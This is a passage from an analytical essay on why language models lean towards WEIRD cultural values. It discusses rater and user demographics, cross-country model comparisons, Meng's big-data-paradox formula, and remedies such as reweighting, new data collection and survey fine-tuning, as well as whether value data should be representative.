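If the lean arises in post-training, it matters who takes part in it. The best-known disclosure suggests that most raters are not American. OpenAI surveyed the contractors behind its InstructGPT models, which it described in 2022, and 22 per cent of those who replied were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American. But only 19 people replied, and their nationality may have mattered less than OpenAI's written instructions about what makes a good answer, since a rater following those instructions would be passing on the company's values as much as their own.

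Users' conversations are another source. Zahra and colleagues sampled conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models' replies. Most of the conversations were in English, so the researchers argue that the site's rankings reflect what English-speaking, technically minded early adopters prefer. The language labels alone can't establish that, since they don't show where the voters live or what they do. But a developer who tunes a model to win those votes is tuning it for the people who use the site, and hardly any of them write in Hindi or Swahili.

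In datasets such as UltraFeedback, a language model judges the responses. Its preferences come from its own pretraining and post-training, so a skew in its web text can pass to another model trained on its judgements. This makes it hard to tell whether the second model's skew came from web text or from later training.

### Comparing models from different countries

If the web text sets a model's values, models from countries with different text should have different values. Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025), in *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*, report such a difference between GPT-4 and a Chinese model. They gave both models 200 dilemmas, scenarios and unfinished sentences, and scored the replies for individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. GPT-4 scored 1.21 for individualism and −1.05 for acceptance of hierarchy, while the Chinese model scored −0.89 and 0.76.

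The study can't show where this difference came from, because the two models differ in their pretraining text, their post-training and their companies' rules about what to say. It is also unclear which Chinese model the researchers tested. The results name Baidu's ERNIE Bot, but the method description mentions only a leading model such as ERNIE Bot or Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen. The researchers asked each model each question only once, so they could not measure random variation in the answers.

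Other comparisons found no such effect. *Computational Orientalism* (Shahid, 2026) cites research by Agarwal and colleagues in which six models made for Indian languages matched Indian survey answers no better than Western models did. An average American respondent was a better guide to Indian values than any of the six. Shahid also compared how GPT-4 and Falcon3-7B, a model from Abu Dhabi, describe the Middle East. The descriptions were scored from 0 to 3, with higher scores for more of the habits that Edward Said called Orientalist, such as treating the region as passive or uniform. Falcon scored 2.18 and GPT-4 scored 1.73.

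Falcon is a much smaller model, and Shahid acknowledges that size could explain the result. Claude did the scoring, without a formal check against independent human coders, and may have given less fluent text lower scores. The study also measures how a model describes a region, not whose values it holds.

Shahid suggests that a developer's country makes a difference only when its training data are largely sealed off from the Western web. That would reconcile the ERNIE Bot and Indian results, but separate post-training could also reconcile them, because Chinese companies write their own example answers and must follow Chinese rules on content.

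The four Chinese models that Nguyen and Ahmad placed on the cultural map all fell in the self-expressive half, alongside the Western ones. This is limited evidence about the source of the skew, because it could mean that all the developers used similar web text, that they used similar post-training data, or that any cheerful assistant would score as self-expressive on the questionnaire. Nguyen and Ahmad favour the last explanation, at least in part, and argue that a model's apparent culture depends at least as much on the survey as on the training data.

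Their figures for Qwen support some of that argument. The 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 come from the same developer and generation, yet they were about 4.6 units apart on the traditional–secular axis. Differences in who wrote the training text can hardly explain so large a gap. But the questionnaire can't fully explain the WEIRD lean, because GPT also resembled WEIRD populations in Atari and colleagues' word-pairing task, which doesn't ask for opinions.

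AceGPT, the model with extra training on Arabic text, might have been the most informative case because it was built on Llama 2, an American model from Meta. But its refusal to answer, which kept it off the map, probably comes from post-training and doesn't show what the model learned from the Arabic text. Even if AceGPT had answered and landed near Sweden, defenders of the corpus explanation could still have attributed the result to all the English text Llama 2 was first trained on.

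### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out what the web text contributes, researchers would need to pretrain models on different populations' writing and test them before any post-training. They could compare models trained on English text from India with models trained on English text from the United States, keeping the language, amount of text, filters and model design the same. They would also need to train several copies of each model, because two models can differ by chance.

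A base model is poor at following instructions, so a questionnaire would work badly. A better test would compare the probabilities the model assigns to possible continuations. For example, after a passage about a widow who can no longer live alone, the test could compare a continuation in which her daughter takes her in with one in which her daughter looks for a care home. People don't always approve of what is likely to happen, so the test should also include how the neighbours react.

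The researchers could then give some copies of each model post-training data from population A, and other copies data from population B. Suppose, as in the earlier example about parental care, that 40 per cent of people in A and 80 per cent in B believe in the duty, and that the writers in each population are typical of it. The table shows what share of a model's answers would support the duty if a single cause determined them.

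| Pretrained on | Post-trained on | If pretraining decides | If post-training decides | If the test decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| A | B | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| B | A | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| B | B | 80% | 80% | 60% |

The 60 per cent figure is arbitrary, since only the agreement between the four models matters in that column. Real results would probably be a mixture, and the experiment would show the proportions. Surveying the people who wrote the text would also help. Without that survey, we couldn't tell whether a model that missed the national average had learned badly or had learned well from writers who were unlike the rest of the country.

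An easier check is already possible because Olmo 3 is available from every stage of training. Anyone could measure its default values at each stage and see when they move towards those of WEIRD countries. Ziaei's results don't show a model's default values, because every prompt named a country and described the respondent's outlook. Following one model through training would show when the skew appears, but not whether different pretraining text would have prevented it.

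The full experiment is practical only for populations that already have a lot of text online. Training even a small language model takes billions of words. There is probably that much text in Indian English, but almost certainly not in Chichewa.

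## Can a larger, reweighted or newly collected record correct the skew?

Collecting more web text, the simplest remedy for a skewed corpus, can leave it just as misleading, because people decide for themselves whether to write. A larger sample usually gives a better estimate, but only if the people in it are chosen at random.

### Why size does not cure selection

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the damage. Suppose we want the average view of a population but know only the views of the people in some record. The record's average minus the true average is

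error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between being in the record and holding the view. It is zero if people who hold the view are as likely to be in the record as people who don't. The share of the population in the record is f, so the middle term shrinks as the record grows and reaches zero when it includes everyone. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of the view, which measures how much people differ on it. If everyone agreed, σ would be zero and one person's opinion would be enough to know everyone's.

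The formula is pure algebra, so it holds however people got into the record. But it assumes that their views are recorded accurately, and web text is often inaccurate when people write to look good.

If 600 million of the world's roughly 6 billion adults write publicly on the web, then f is 0.1 and the middle term is √(0.9 / 0.1) = 3. If ρ is 0.05, the error is 0.15 standard deviations. A random sample of *n* people has a typical error of σ/√*n*, so a sample of about 44 would be about as accurate.

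Even a correlation of 0.05 between holding a belief and writing can skew the record, and a small difference in behaviour is enough to produce it. Suppose half of all adults believe that grown children owe their parents care. If 8.5 per cent of the believers write, compared with 11.5 per cent of everyone else, the correlation is −0.05 and believers make up only 42.5 per cent of the writers.

More pages from the same 600 million people would not change f. Doubling the number of writers while ρ stayed the same would reduce the error to 0.10 standard deviations. Halving ρ would reduce it to 0.075, which would take more than 1.8 billion writers if ρ stayed the same. The usual margin of error shrinks as the record grows, even if the estimate is wrong, so a larger record can make people more confident in a wrong estimate. Meng calls this the big data paradox.

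Nobody has measured ρ for a web corpus. Researchers can't calculate it from the corpus alone, because everyone in it wrote something, so they need the true average from another source. For surveys of voting intention, election results provide that average. Using a large survey from 2016, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for Americans reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump. Even with a correlation that small, reports from 2.3 million people, 1 per cent of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

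At f = 0.1, a ρ of that size would make the record as good as a random sample of about 4,400 people, which is adequate for most purposes. But web platforms don't try to recruit balanced samples, as pollsters do, and Pew's Twitter study suggests a much larger correlation. About 22 per cent of American adults used Twitter at the time, and 66 per cent of them said that immigrants strengthen the country, compared with 57 per cent of all adults. Those figures imply a ρ of about 0.10 on that question.

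Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States show how large the error can be. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three of them with official figures in *Are We There Yet?* One recruited about 250,000 Facebook users a week, the Census Bureau's had about 75,000 respondents, and one by the polling firm Ipsos had about 1,000. The two large surveys were the biased ones. According to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021), by the end of May 2021 the Facebook survey put uptake at 70 per cent when the official figure was 53 per cent, and the Census Bureau's survey was 14 points too high. When it announced the study, Jesus College, Oxford, drew a comparison with a random sample of 10 people, which would typically be off by about 16 points on such a question.

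### Where a model differs from an average

A training corpus weights people by how much they write, which could increase the error. Meng also gives a version of the formula for records that weight people unequally. The middle term becomes √((1 − f + c²) / f), where c is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, and ρ becomes the correlation between a person's weight and their view. If the most active tenth of writers produced 80 per cent of the text, as they do on Twitter, and people within each of the two groups wrote equal amounts, c² would be about 5.4. With ρ still at 0.05, the error would rise from 0.15 to 0.40 standard deviations.

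A language model learns which views go with which speakers and settings, so it could describe Indian views on marriage accurately even if Indians wrote a small part of its training text. The skew would then matter most when nobody has told the model whose views to use.

Selection still biases a model that represents each population separately, because the formula also applies within each population. If only 1 per cent of a country's adults write publicly, the formula's middle term is about 10, and a ρ of 0.05 produces an error of half a standard deviation. A model asked to answer as someone from that country would give the views of the unusual minority who write publicly.

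A model's default answer can also be further from the population's average than the corpus is. Liu and colleagues found that models tend to exaggerate an imbalance in their example answers, so Meng's formula doesn't predict a model's error. It does show that more text from the same process would leave the model learning from a skewed record.

### Reweighting the people who did write

Pollsters who reach too few old people usually give more weight to the answers of those they do reach. A developer could similarly repeat text from under-represented groups during training, or sample less from everyone else.

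In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 100 write online. Older people are less likely to write and more likely to believe in a duty to care for parents. Each writer's weight is the number of adults in the writer's age group divided by the number of writers in that group. The last two columns show two possible groups of writers, one typical of its age groups and one not.

| | Adults | Believers | Writers | Weight | Believers among typical writers | Believers among untypical writers |
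|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 600 | 300 | 80 | 7.5 | 40 | 32 |
| 50 and over | 400 | 300 | 20 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Share before weighting | | 60% | | | 55% | 42% |
| Share after weighting | | | | | 60% | 44% |

When the people who write are typical of their age group, weighting by age recovers the true figure of 60 per cent. When believers of every age are too busy caring for someone to write, it recovers only 2 of the 18 missing points, because it corrects for the shortage of older writers but not for the differences between older people who write and those who don't.

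Weighting by age would work here only if age explained the whole link between whether people write and what they believe. Adding caring duties to the weights would help, but the developer would have to know which writers were carers. If a group has no writers, no weight can help, because there are no documents to weight. Statisticians often merge such a group with a similar one, which means assuming that the two groups think alike.

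*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2024) examined the international version of the Facebook survey in India, where it had a median of 25,000 respondents. Even after weighting, the survey overestimated vaccination by an average of 37 percentage points between May and September 2021. A conventional survey with about 2,700 respondents was off by 14 points, so careful design greatly reduced the error but did not remove it.

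Web text is harder to reweight than a survey because little of it comes with the author's age, sex or education. Three-quarters of the documents that Al Ghussin and colleagues examined don't have a country label. Language is easier to detect, but balancing languages could preserve an imbalance within each one. When Sahu and colleagues labelled the places that web pages describe, Spain accounted for 32 per cent of the cultural material in Spanish and Mexico for 13 per cent, although Mexico has more than twice as many people. Increasing the share of Spanish text would therefore add more text about Spain than about any other country.

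Very large weights also make an estimate sensitive to individual documents. Researchers traced 546 Chichewa documents to Malawi. For these to count as much per head of population as the British English documents, each would need about 800,000 times the weight of a British one. A model would probably memorize them, and one eccentric author's views could count as those of much of the country.

Meng argues that such weights often reduce the error but hardly ever bring it close to that of a random sample. The ideal weight is one divided by a person's chance of being in the record, but nobody knows that chance when people join the record by choice. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000 and a developer estimates 1 in 10,000, that person counts ten times as much as they should.

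### Collecting text from people who are missing

The cheapest way to add to the record is to search harder for what people have already published. Common Crawl, the archive behind most open training sets, has asked volunteers to suggest websites in languages its crawler rarely finds, and has worked with other organizations to improve the software that recognizes those languages. English still dominates its recent crawls, so the effect on the overall mix must be small, but even a few thousand extra pages would matter for a language that has only hundreds. Searching can't reach people who have published nothing, such as those in a district where nobody has time to write, so someone has to go and ask them.

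Other projects commission new material. For Aya, fluent speakers of more than 60 languages wrote or edited about 204,000 instructions and answers. For PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries described their backgrounds and what they wanted from a chatbot, then rated models' replies in about 8,000 conversations. Sahu and colleagues found that both datasets are far richer in cultural content than ordinary post-training data.

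They are also small. By Sahu and colleagues' labels, the part of Aya they examined contains about 91,000 cultural items, while the part they examined of Dolci, a general instruction dataset, contains about 182,000 because it is so much larger. If a developer simply added Aya to a general dataset, other material would still dominate the mixture. Meng argues that when researchers combine a small source of good quality with a large, poor one, they should give the small one far more weight than its size suggests.

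Aya and PRISM are less clearly of good quality in Meng's sense. People who join an AI project need a device, spare time and some interest in the subject, so volunteers from one country may resemble volunteers elsewhere more than they resemble their own neighbours. PRISM at least records who its participants are, so a developer can see which groups are missing and reweight the rest.

A random sample of 1,000 adults would estimate the average view with a typical error of about 0.03 standard deviations, a fifth of the error from the 600 million writers. In practice, some of the people chosen refuse or can't be found, so even the World Values Survey has some selection bias.

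Interviews with a random sample of people can't replace web text in pretraining, because they produce too little text. If 2,000 people each gave a two-hour interview, speaking at 150 words a minute, the transcripts would come to about 36 million words. Even a small language model needs billions. Developers could use the interviews in post-training, or to check what a model has learned.

New text should also come from people who hold the values in question, not just people who write the language. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* cites an experiment by Yuu Jinnai that separated language from values. A model trained on English text expressing Japanese moral norms did better than one trained on Japanese text expressing Western norms. Translating an American dataset into 60 languages would therefore do little to represent the values of the people who speak them.

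What people write also depends on the instructions they get. In Kamath and colleagues' study, caption writers mentioned what was absent from a photograph when asked to, but almost never otherwise.

### Labelling what the record already contains

A developer can also get more from existing text by labelling it. Sahu and colleagues raised a model's score on social norms this way. They translated 50,000 English instructions into 66 other languages and trained two copies of a 3.35-billion-parameter model on the result. For one copy, they labelled the prompts and answers by culture, place, subject and task, but left all the labels off half of the prompts, which encouraged the model to infer them.

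| Test | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms in different countries (NormAd) | 65.4 | 73.4 |
| Avoiding social stereotypes (BBQ) | 41.3 | 47.3 |
| Everyday cultural facts (BLEnD) | 30.0 | 29.0 |
| General knowledge (Global MMLU) | 44.9 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics (MGSM) | 55.1 | 55.1 |

The gain on norms is large for a method that adds no new examples. The slight fall on everyday facts is unsurprising, since adding labels doesn't supply facts missing from the text, such as what people in Ethiopia eat for breakfast. These results come from one small model, and all its instructions were originally in English. It is also uncertain whether a model that is more accurate about a country's norms would give those norms more weight in its advice.

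### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Developers could also correct a finished model by training it on answers from a representative survey. This avoids the skew in who writes on the web. Two studies from September 2026 tried this, and both found that it created new errors.

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, by Antoni Czolgowski and Abel Iyasele, focuses on the people whom models represent worst. They divided World Values Survey respondents from the United States, Slovakia and China into 63 types by country, sex, age and education. They asked each model 100 times how important God is to a person of each type, on a scale from 1 to 10. They measured misfit as the average distance the model's answers would have to move to match the distribution of respondents' answers, as a share of the largest possible distance. If everyone answered 10 and the model always answered 7, the misfit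 would be 3/9, or 0.33.

On the question about God, the five types of people whose answers Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, matched worst were all American. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, for example, 37 per cent answered 10, but Bielik answered 5 about 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained Bielik on the most common answers that these five types gave to 236 questions unrelated to religion. After this training, the misfit on the question about God fell for all five types, by an average of 16.8 per cent.

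The same training increased the misfit for Chinese types by an average of 50.2 per cent and made it worse for 20 of the 23. The misfit for Slovak types fell by 10.4 per cent. The five types that Bielik fitted worst were all American before training and all Chinese people aged 50 or over afterwards. The average misfit across the 58 types outside the training set showed no statistically significant change, because the gains and losses partly cancelled out.

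Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute this result to the training pushing every answer up the scale towards the religious American average, including answers for secular Chinese people. Their other experiment makes this doubtful. They trained Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model, on answers from five Chinese types, and its misfit for those types rose by an average of 13.9 per cent. In the case they illustrate, its answers about God also moved up the scale, although Chinese respondents average only 2.8. Both models may have learned to choose higher numbers, whatever the population. One test question and three countries are too few to settle this, but the study shows that developers need to check every group after correcting a few.

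Separate corrections might avoid the trade-off. The paper describes an earlier project, OpinionGPT, which trained 11 add-ons for a single model, each reflecting a region, political side, sex or age group. Users choose whose perspective they want. A correction for Americans then doesn't affect answers about China, but someone still has to select the right add-on, and it can still treat everyone in a group as having the same views.

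### How higher accuracy can hide lost disagreement

Ziaei tested whether training a model on survey answers preserves disagreement within countries. The training set had 100,000 answers to 15 World Values Survey questions from respondents in 12 countries. Ziaei started with a version of Tulu 3 that had already been through preference training, and trained it further by showing it which of two answers to prefer. The model then predicted individual respondents' answers to six other questions from short descriptions of the respondents.

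After this training, the model's accuracy rose from 49.7 to 57.9 per cent, the highest of any model in the study and about five percentage points better than always giving each question's most common answer. Its overall distribution of answers also moved closer to people's. But its answers became less varied relative to people's, with the ratio of standard deviations falling from 0.64 to 0.50.

| Country | Answers predicted correctly | Share of human spread kept |
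|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 60.9% | 11% |
| Ethiopia | 66.5% | 16% |
| Kenya | 51.7% | 25% |
| Indonesia | 68.2% | 28% |
| Bangladesh | 62.9% | 33% |
| Brazil | 51.1% | 55% |
| China | 53.9% | 60% |
| Netherlands | 58.9% | 70% |
| Germany | 56.9% | 71% |
| United States | 53.1% | 73% |
| Australia | 57.5% | 79% |
| Britain | 53.5% | 87% |

The model gave nearly the same answers for all 660 Nigerian respondents, and was often right because many Nigerians do give the most common answer. Its higher accuracy for Nigerians than for Americans therefore doesn't show that it understood Nigerians better.

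Training a model for accuracy encourages this behaviour. Suppose ten people fit the same description, and six of them answer 2 while four answer 3. A model that always predicts 2 is right 60 per cent of the time. One that reproduces their disagreement, by randomly predicting 2 in 60 per cent of cases and 3 in the rest, is right only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Since the description doesn't identify who disagrees, a model trained to predict individuals' answers accurately learns to ignore the minority.

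This can't be the whole explanation. Ziaei estimates that the best possible single guesses from these descriptions would keep about 31 per cent of the human spread on average. The model's answers keep less than that for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, and roughly twice that or more for the Western countries. The comparison is rough because the 31 per cent is an average, not a figure for each country, but it suggests that the model ignored differences between Nigerians that were in their descriptions.

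Making the model's choices more random didn't restore the spread. A setting called temperature controls how often a model departs from its most likely answer. At 0 it always gives that answer, and at 1 it draws answers according to their probabilities. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7 per cent of the predictions and moved the ratio from 0.50 to 0.51, because the model had come to assign its most likely answers such high probability that sampling rarely produced another. Ziaei did not test temperatures above 1, which would produce more variety but not necessarily the right kind.

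Different rewards didn't help either. Ziaei trained the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B with a reward for matching each respondent's answer, and hardly anything changed. A second reward depended on how common an answer was among people in the same country. A model earns the most from this reward by always giving the most common answer, which doesn't preserve the distribution. Accuracy rose from 38.4 to 47.5 per cent, but the ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

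The best repair was a crude one in which Ziaei sent a random 5 per cent of the questions to the original Qwen model, which had no survey training. In a test on held-out data, this raised the ratio from 0.51 to 0.62 and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points. Nigeria's ratio rose from 0.13 to 0.36. Some of the added variety must be error, because the original Qwen answered only 39 per cent of questions correctly, and wrong answers also increase the spread. But the overall distribution of answers moved slightly closer to people's.

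These results come from six test questions with English prompts, and other training methods might do better. For example, training a model to predict the whole distribution of each group's answers would not reward dropping minority answers.

Richer descriptions of people might also help. Ziaei cites research by Park and colleagues, who gave models transcripts of two-hour interviews with participants. The models predicted the participants' survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Long interviews are expensive, but they record some of what makes two 40-year-old Ethiopian churchgoers disagree.

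### Which remedy fits which loss

These remedies repair different kinds of loss, so a developer who chose the wrong one could spend a lot of money without correcting the skew. The table gives a judgement on each, based on the experiments above and on how the methods work.

| Remedy | Missing people | Missing topics | Unsaid norms | Speech that differs from conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More text from the same sources | Little help | Some help | Little help | No help |
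| Searching for neglected languages | Helps if they have published | Some help | Little help | No help |
| Reweighting | Helps if a group's writers are typical of it | No help if nobody wrote about them | No help if nobody wrote them down | No help |
| Commissioning new text | Helps, especially with random sampling | Helps if the request covers them | Helps if someone knows what to ask | Little help |
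| Labelling existing text | No help | No help | May help a model apply stated norms | No help |
| Fine-tuning on survey answers | Helps with averages, can erase minorities | Helps on the survey's subjects | Little help | No help |

The easiest gap to fix is the absence of some people from the record, because researchers have known for a century how to draw a sample. Missing topics are harder to fix because someone has to notice that they are missing. A survey can correct what a model has learned about divorce but add nothing about how families share a kitchen, if none of its questions cover that.

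Recording norms that people leave unsaid requires something closer to fieldwork. Insiders and outsiders overlook different norms, so a project would probably need interviewers of both kinds. Asking what would embarrass a guest, or what a child gets told off for, may also reveal norms that a direct question about values would miss.

None of these remedies does much to correct the gap between what people say and what they do. Even a perfectly representative collection would record only what people say, as the World Values Survey does. Researchers would also need to observe some of the same people, or at least have them report what they had done in the past hour, as Hofmann and colleagues did. They could do this with a few thousand volunteers, but people who agree to be observed may behave unusually well, and many others would refuse.

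## Should a record used to teach values be representative at all?

A record of what people value can be used to describe those values or to guide a model's behavior, and skew matters differently for each. Skew makes descriptions inaccurate. If a charity asks what Kenyans think about divorce, for example, an answer that fits Germans better than Kenyans is wrong. But when the record shapes the advice a model gives and the limits on what it will do, the guidance could still be good despite the skew, if the people who wrote most of the record happened to be right.

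In Ziaei's test, GPT-4o predicted that everyone would say a man is never justified in beating his wife. The prediction was wrong about Kenyans' views, but "never" is the right advice to give a husband, however many people disagree.

For description, then, the record should match the population, including its disagreements. For guidance, people could reasonably want at least four different things.

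### Four aims and one marriage

Suppose a woman of 26 asks a chatbot whether she has a duty to marry the man her parents have chosen, though she would rather marry someone else. Suppose also that the world has only 1,000 adults, in five cultures. The largest culture has 600 adults, and 70 per cent of them think children should obey their parents about whom to marry. The other four have 100 adults each, and in each of them 30 per cent think so.

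| Aim | Support for a duty to obey | What the model would tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for each person | 54% | She ought to obey |
| Equal weight for each culture | 38% | She has no such duty |
| What people would endorse on reflection | Unknown | Depends on how people would change their minds |
| A floor of rights | Makes no difference | Nobody may force her to marry |

Giving each person equal weight is appealing in the same way as one person, one vote, but it counts a stranger's opinion about a woman's marriage as much as her own. Russell's proposal avoids this because it counts what people want for their lives, and she has far more at stake in her marriage than a stranger does.

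Giving each culture equal weight keeps large populations from outweighing small ones, but someone has to decide what counts as a culture. If researchers counted the largest culture as six regional ones of 100 people each, support for the duty would go back up to 54 per cent without anyone changing their mind. Treating each country as a culture gives the ten thousand or so people of Tuvalu the same weight as India's 1.4 billion. Using a culture's average to represent everyone in it also hides the views of a daughter who disagrees with her neighbours.

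The third aim is to follow the values people would hold if they knew the relevant facts and had heard the other side. If half the believers in the largest culture stopped believing in the duty after listening to women whose parents had forced them to marry, support would fall to 33 per cent. If instead half the doubters in the small cultures came to think that parents choose more wisely than their children, support would rise to 68 per cent. A developer can't observe these considered views and would have to guess at them, probably by assuming that other people would reach the developer's own opinions on reflection.

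Basic rights don't depend on how many people support them. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, requires the free consent of both spouses. A model that respected it would tell the woman that nobody may marry her off against her will, even if 99 per cent of people thought otherwise. But a person can have a right to refuse and still have a duty to agree, so the model needs something besides rights to guide the rest of its answer.

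A minimum standard for values also needs a source. Forty-eight of the UN's 58 members voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and none voted against it, but Saudi Arabia abstained, partly over equal rights in marriage, and much of Africa and Asia was still under colonial rule and had no vote. Later regional charters agree with much of the Declaration. The Arab Charter and the declaration by ASEAN, the South-East Asian bloc, both require consent to marriage. The African Charter adds a duty to respect one's parents at all times, but the requirement of consent came only in a later protocol on women's rights.

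These aims call for different records. Giving equal weight to people or to cultures requires a sample of opinions, in proportions that depend on which of the two is weighted equally. To work out what people would endorse on reflection, a machine would need arguments, testimony and accounts of people changing their minds. A floor of rights requires a text that people have agreed on and enough reports from people whose rights have been violated to show what the text means in practice. Such reports are often missing from the web for the same reasons that other people's lives are.

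### Do less Western models conflict more with human rights?

If opinions in under-represented countries conflict with rights more often, a more representative model might be worse at respecting rights. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tested this on five models, including BLOOM, an open model trained on text in 46 languages.

They first measured how close each model is to WEIRD countries. Like Atari and colleagues, they compared its answers on the World Values Survey with those of each country's respondents, then ranked the countries by similarity. They also ranked the countries by each part of the acronym, using, for example, average years of schooling for "educated" and Freedom House's political rights scores for "democratic". They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

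Three of the models, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, then judged each answer against the Universal Declaration and the three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of them labeled it as conflicting with an article. The table shows the match with Western and democratic countries, then the percentage of answers that violated each document.

| Model | Western | Democratic | Universal Declaration | ASEAN | Arab Charter | African Charter |
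|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 0.30 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.30 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 per cent more likely to violate human rights. Those figures match the two models' gaps with GPT-4 on the Universal Declaration, which are 3.7 and 2.1 percentage points. The gaps with GPT-3.5, which the researchers describe as the most WEIRD of the five models, are only 1.7 and 0.1 points. On all three regional charters, BLOOM had fewer violations than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 did best on every document, but the table shows no steady relationship between how WEIRD a model is and how often it violates human rights.

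The differences are also small for a survey of this size. The survey categories that Zhou and colleagues list contain 279 questions. If each model gave one scored answer per question, the 1.7-point gap between BLOOM and GPT-3.5 amounts to about five answers. The researchers give no margin of error for these percentages.

They checked the judges by hand, on 150 answers and only for the Universal Declaration, and found that the judges were right 91 per cent of the time. That is only five points better than a judge that never found a violation would have done if about 14 per cent of the answers were real violations. The judges' mistakes were mostly on answers that had also divided the two human annotators, who disagreed mainly about gender equality and discrimination, the subjects on which one would most like to compare the models.

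Some of the answers counted as violations describe what happens, not what the model thinks is right. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are prevented from running "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights. The survey question asks what happens in the respondent's country, so in many places that answer is true. This scoring treats a description as guidance, and it would penalize a model for reporting an abuse.

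Even a reliable gap would not show that making a model less WEIRD makes it worse on rights, because the five models differ in age, size and training as well as in their data. BLOOM, from 2022, is older and weaker than GPT-4. If it answered partly at random, its answers would look less like those of any particular country and would also include some objectionable options by chance. All five models are now old.

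The survey answers are better evidence that representation and rights conflict on some questions. Zhou and colleagues report that 91 per cent of New Zealanders said a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 23 per cent of people in Tajikistan. A model that gave people in Tajikistan advice based on the most common views there would sometimes excuse violence. But this experiment can't show that making a model's training text more representative causes the conflict.

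### The case for a liberal skew

Some people welcome the Western lean of current models. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Will American soft power triumph through AI?* (2025), calls it one of "the biggest soft power victories in all of world history". He thinks Chinese models lean the same way. In another passage, in New Savanna's *Will American soft power triumph through AI?* (2025), he says models have "souls rooted in the ideals of Western civilization", by which he means Western ideas of rationality, discourse and objectivity.

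Cowen celebrates the triumph of WEIRD values more than he argues for it. Two years earlier, he had answered "Yes, in short" to the title question of Marginal Revolution's *Does GPT represent a triumph of WEIRD values?*, and his only support was the finding by Atari and colleagues that GPT's answers are most like those of Americans and people culturally close to them. That finding shows that WEIRD values are winning, but not that they deserve to. His enthusiasm is also qualified, since he expects models to make the rest of the world a bit more "woke", for better or worse.

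Andrew Ng makes a more explicitly political case in Noema's *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*. He notes that many African countries are adopting Chinese models, and asks whether we want AI to tell stories about liberty and democratic values or stories that reflect other nations' values. According to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*, a 2023 Chinese law requires generative AI to "uphold core socialist values". If a model loses its liberal lean, its new values may therefore come from a government rather than from the people the web left out.

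Zhou and colleagues come closest to a moral argument. They took the survey questions on which models' answers were most like those of WEIRD countries and grouped them into five themes. They link four of these, including social and moral values and attitudes to immigration, to human rights and progressive ideals, so they think a WEIRD lean may be a strength. This is persuasive on wife-beating, because a woman who asks whether her husband may hit her is better off with an answer that leans WEIRD.

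But the skew also brings in many other attitudes. When GPT-3.5 was asked how much confidence it had in institutions such as the police, it answered "quite a lot", as did 60 per cent of Germans. Only 31 per cent of Libyans gave that answer, and 48 per cent had little or no confidence. Trusting the police is not a human right, and Libyans who distrust them may have good reason to, so a model that passed on the German attitude could give them dangerous advice.

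The skew also brings individualism. The woman whose parents have chosen a husband has a right to refuse him, and a WEIRD model will probably tell her so. Its advice may also treat her parents' wishes as interference or assume that she should put her own happiness ahead of her family's, which no human rights charter requires. Jeripity Venkata's audit of chatbots' advice suggests this worry is realistic, since most of the advice favoured the individual even when the user's country was available to the model.

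A developer who wants the rights without the rest could write them down and train the model to follow them. Zhou and colleagues recommend a version of this called Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from a list of written principles, though they expect it to resolve the tension only partly. Written principles have an advantage over a lucky skew because people can read them and object to them. They also stay in place if the mix of people who write online changes, while the skew lasts only if future writers share the same liberal views.

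The other reply to Cowen and Ng is that the people left out of the record had no say in it. This objection has limited force for basic rights, since a woman's right not to marry against her will doesn't depend on whether anyone consulted her village. It is much stronger for questions that rights leave open, such as how much a grown child owes an ageing mother. The people who write most have no special authority on these questions and may also know less about them. Someone who has lived with three generations in two rooms knows things about the comfort and strain of it that someone who has only read about it doesn't.

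### Can any sample of opinion say what ought to be done?

Counting opinions more fairly would not help if opinions can't settle moral questions. Researchers argued about this in 2021 over Delphi, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that gave a moral verdict on any situation a user typed in. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) explain in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that they trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations from existing datasets. Crowd workers had made the judgements, and many of the situations came from Reddit forums and an advice column.

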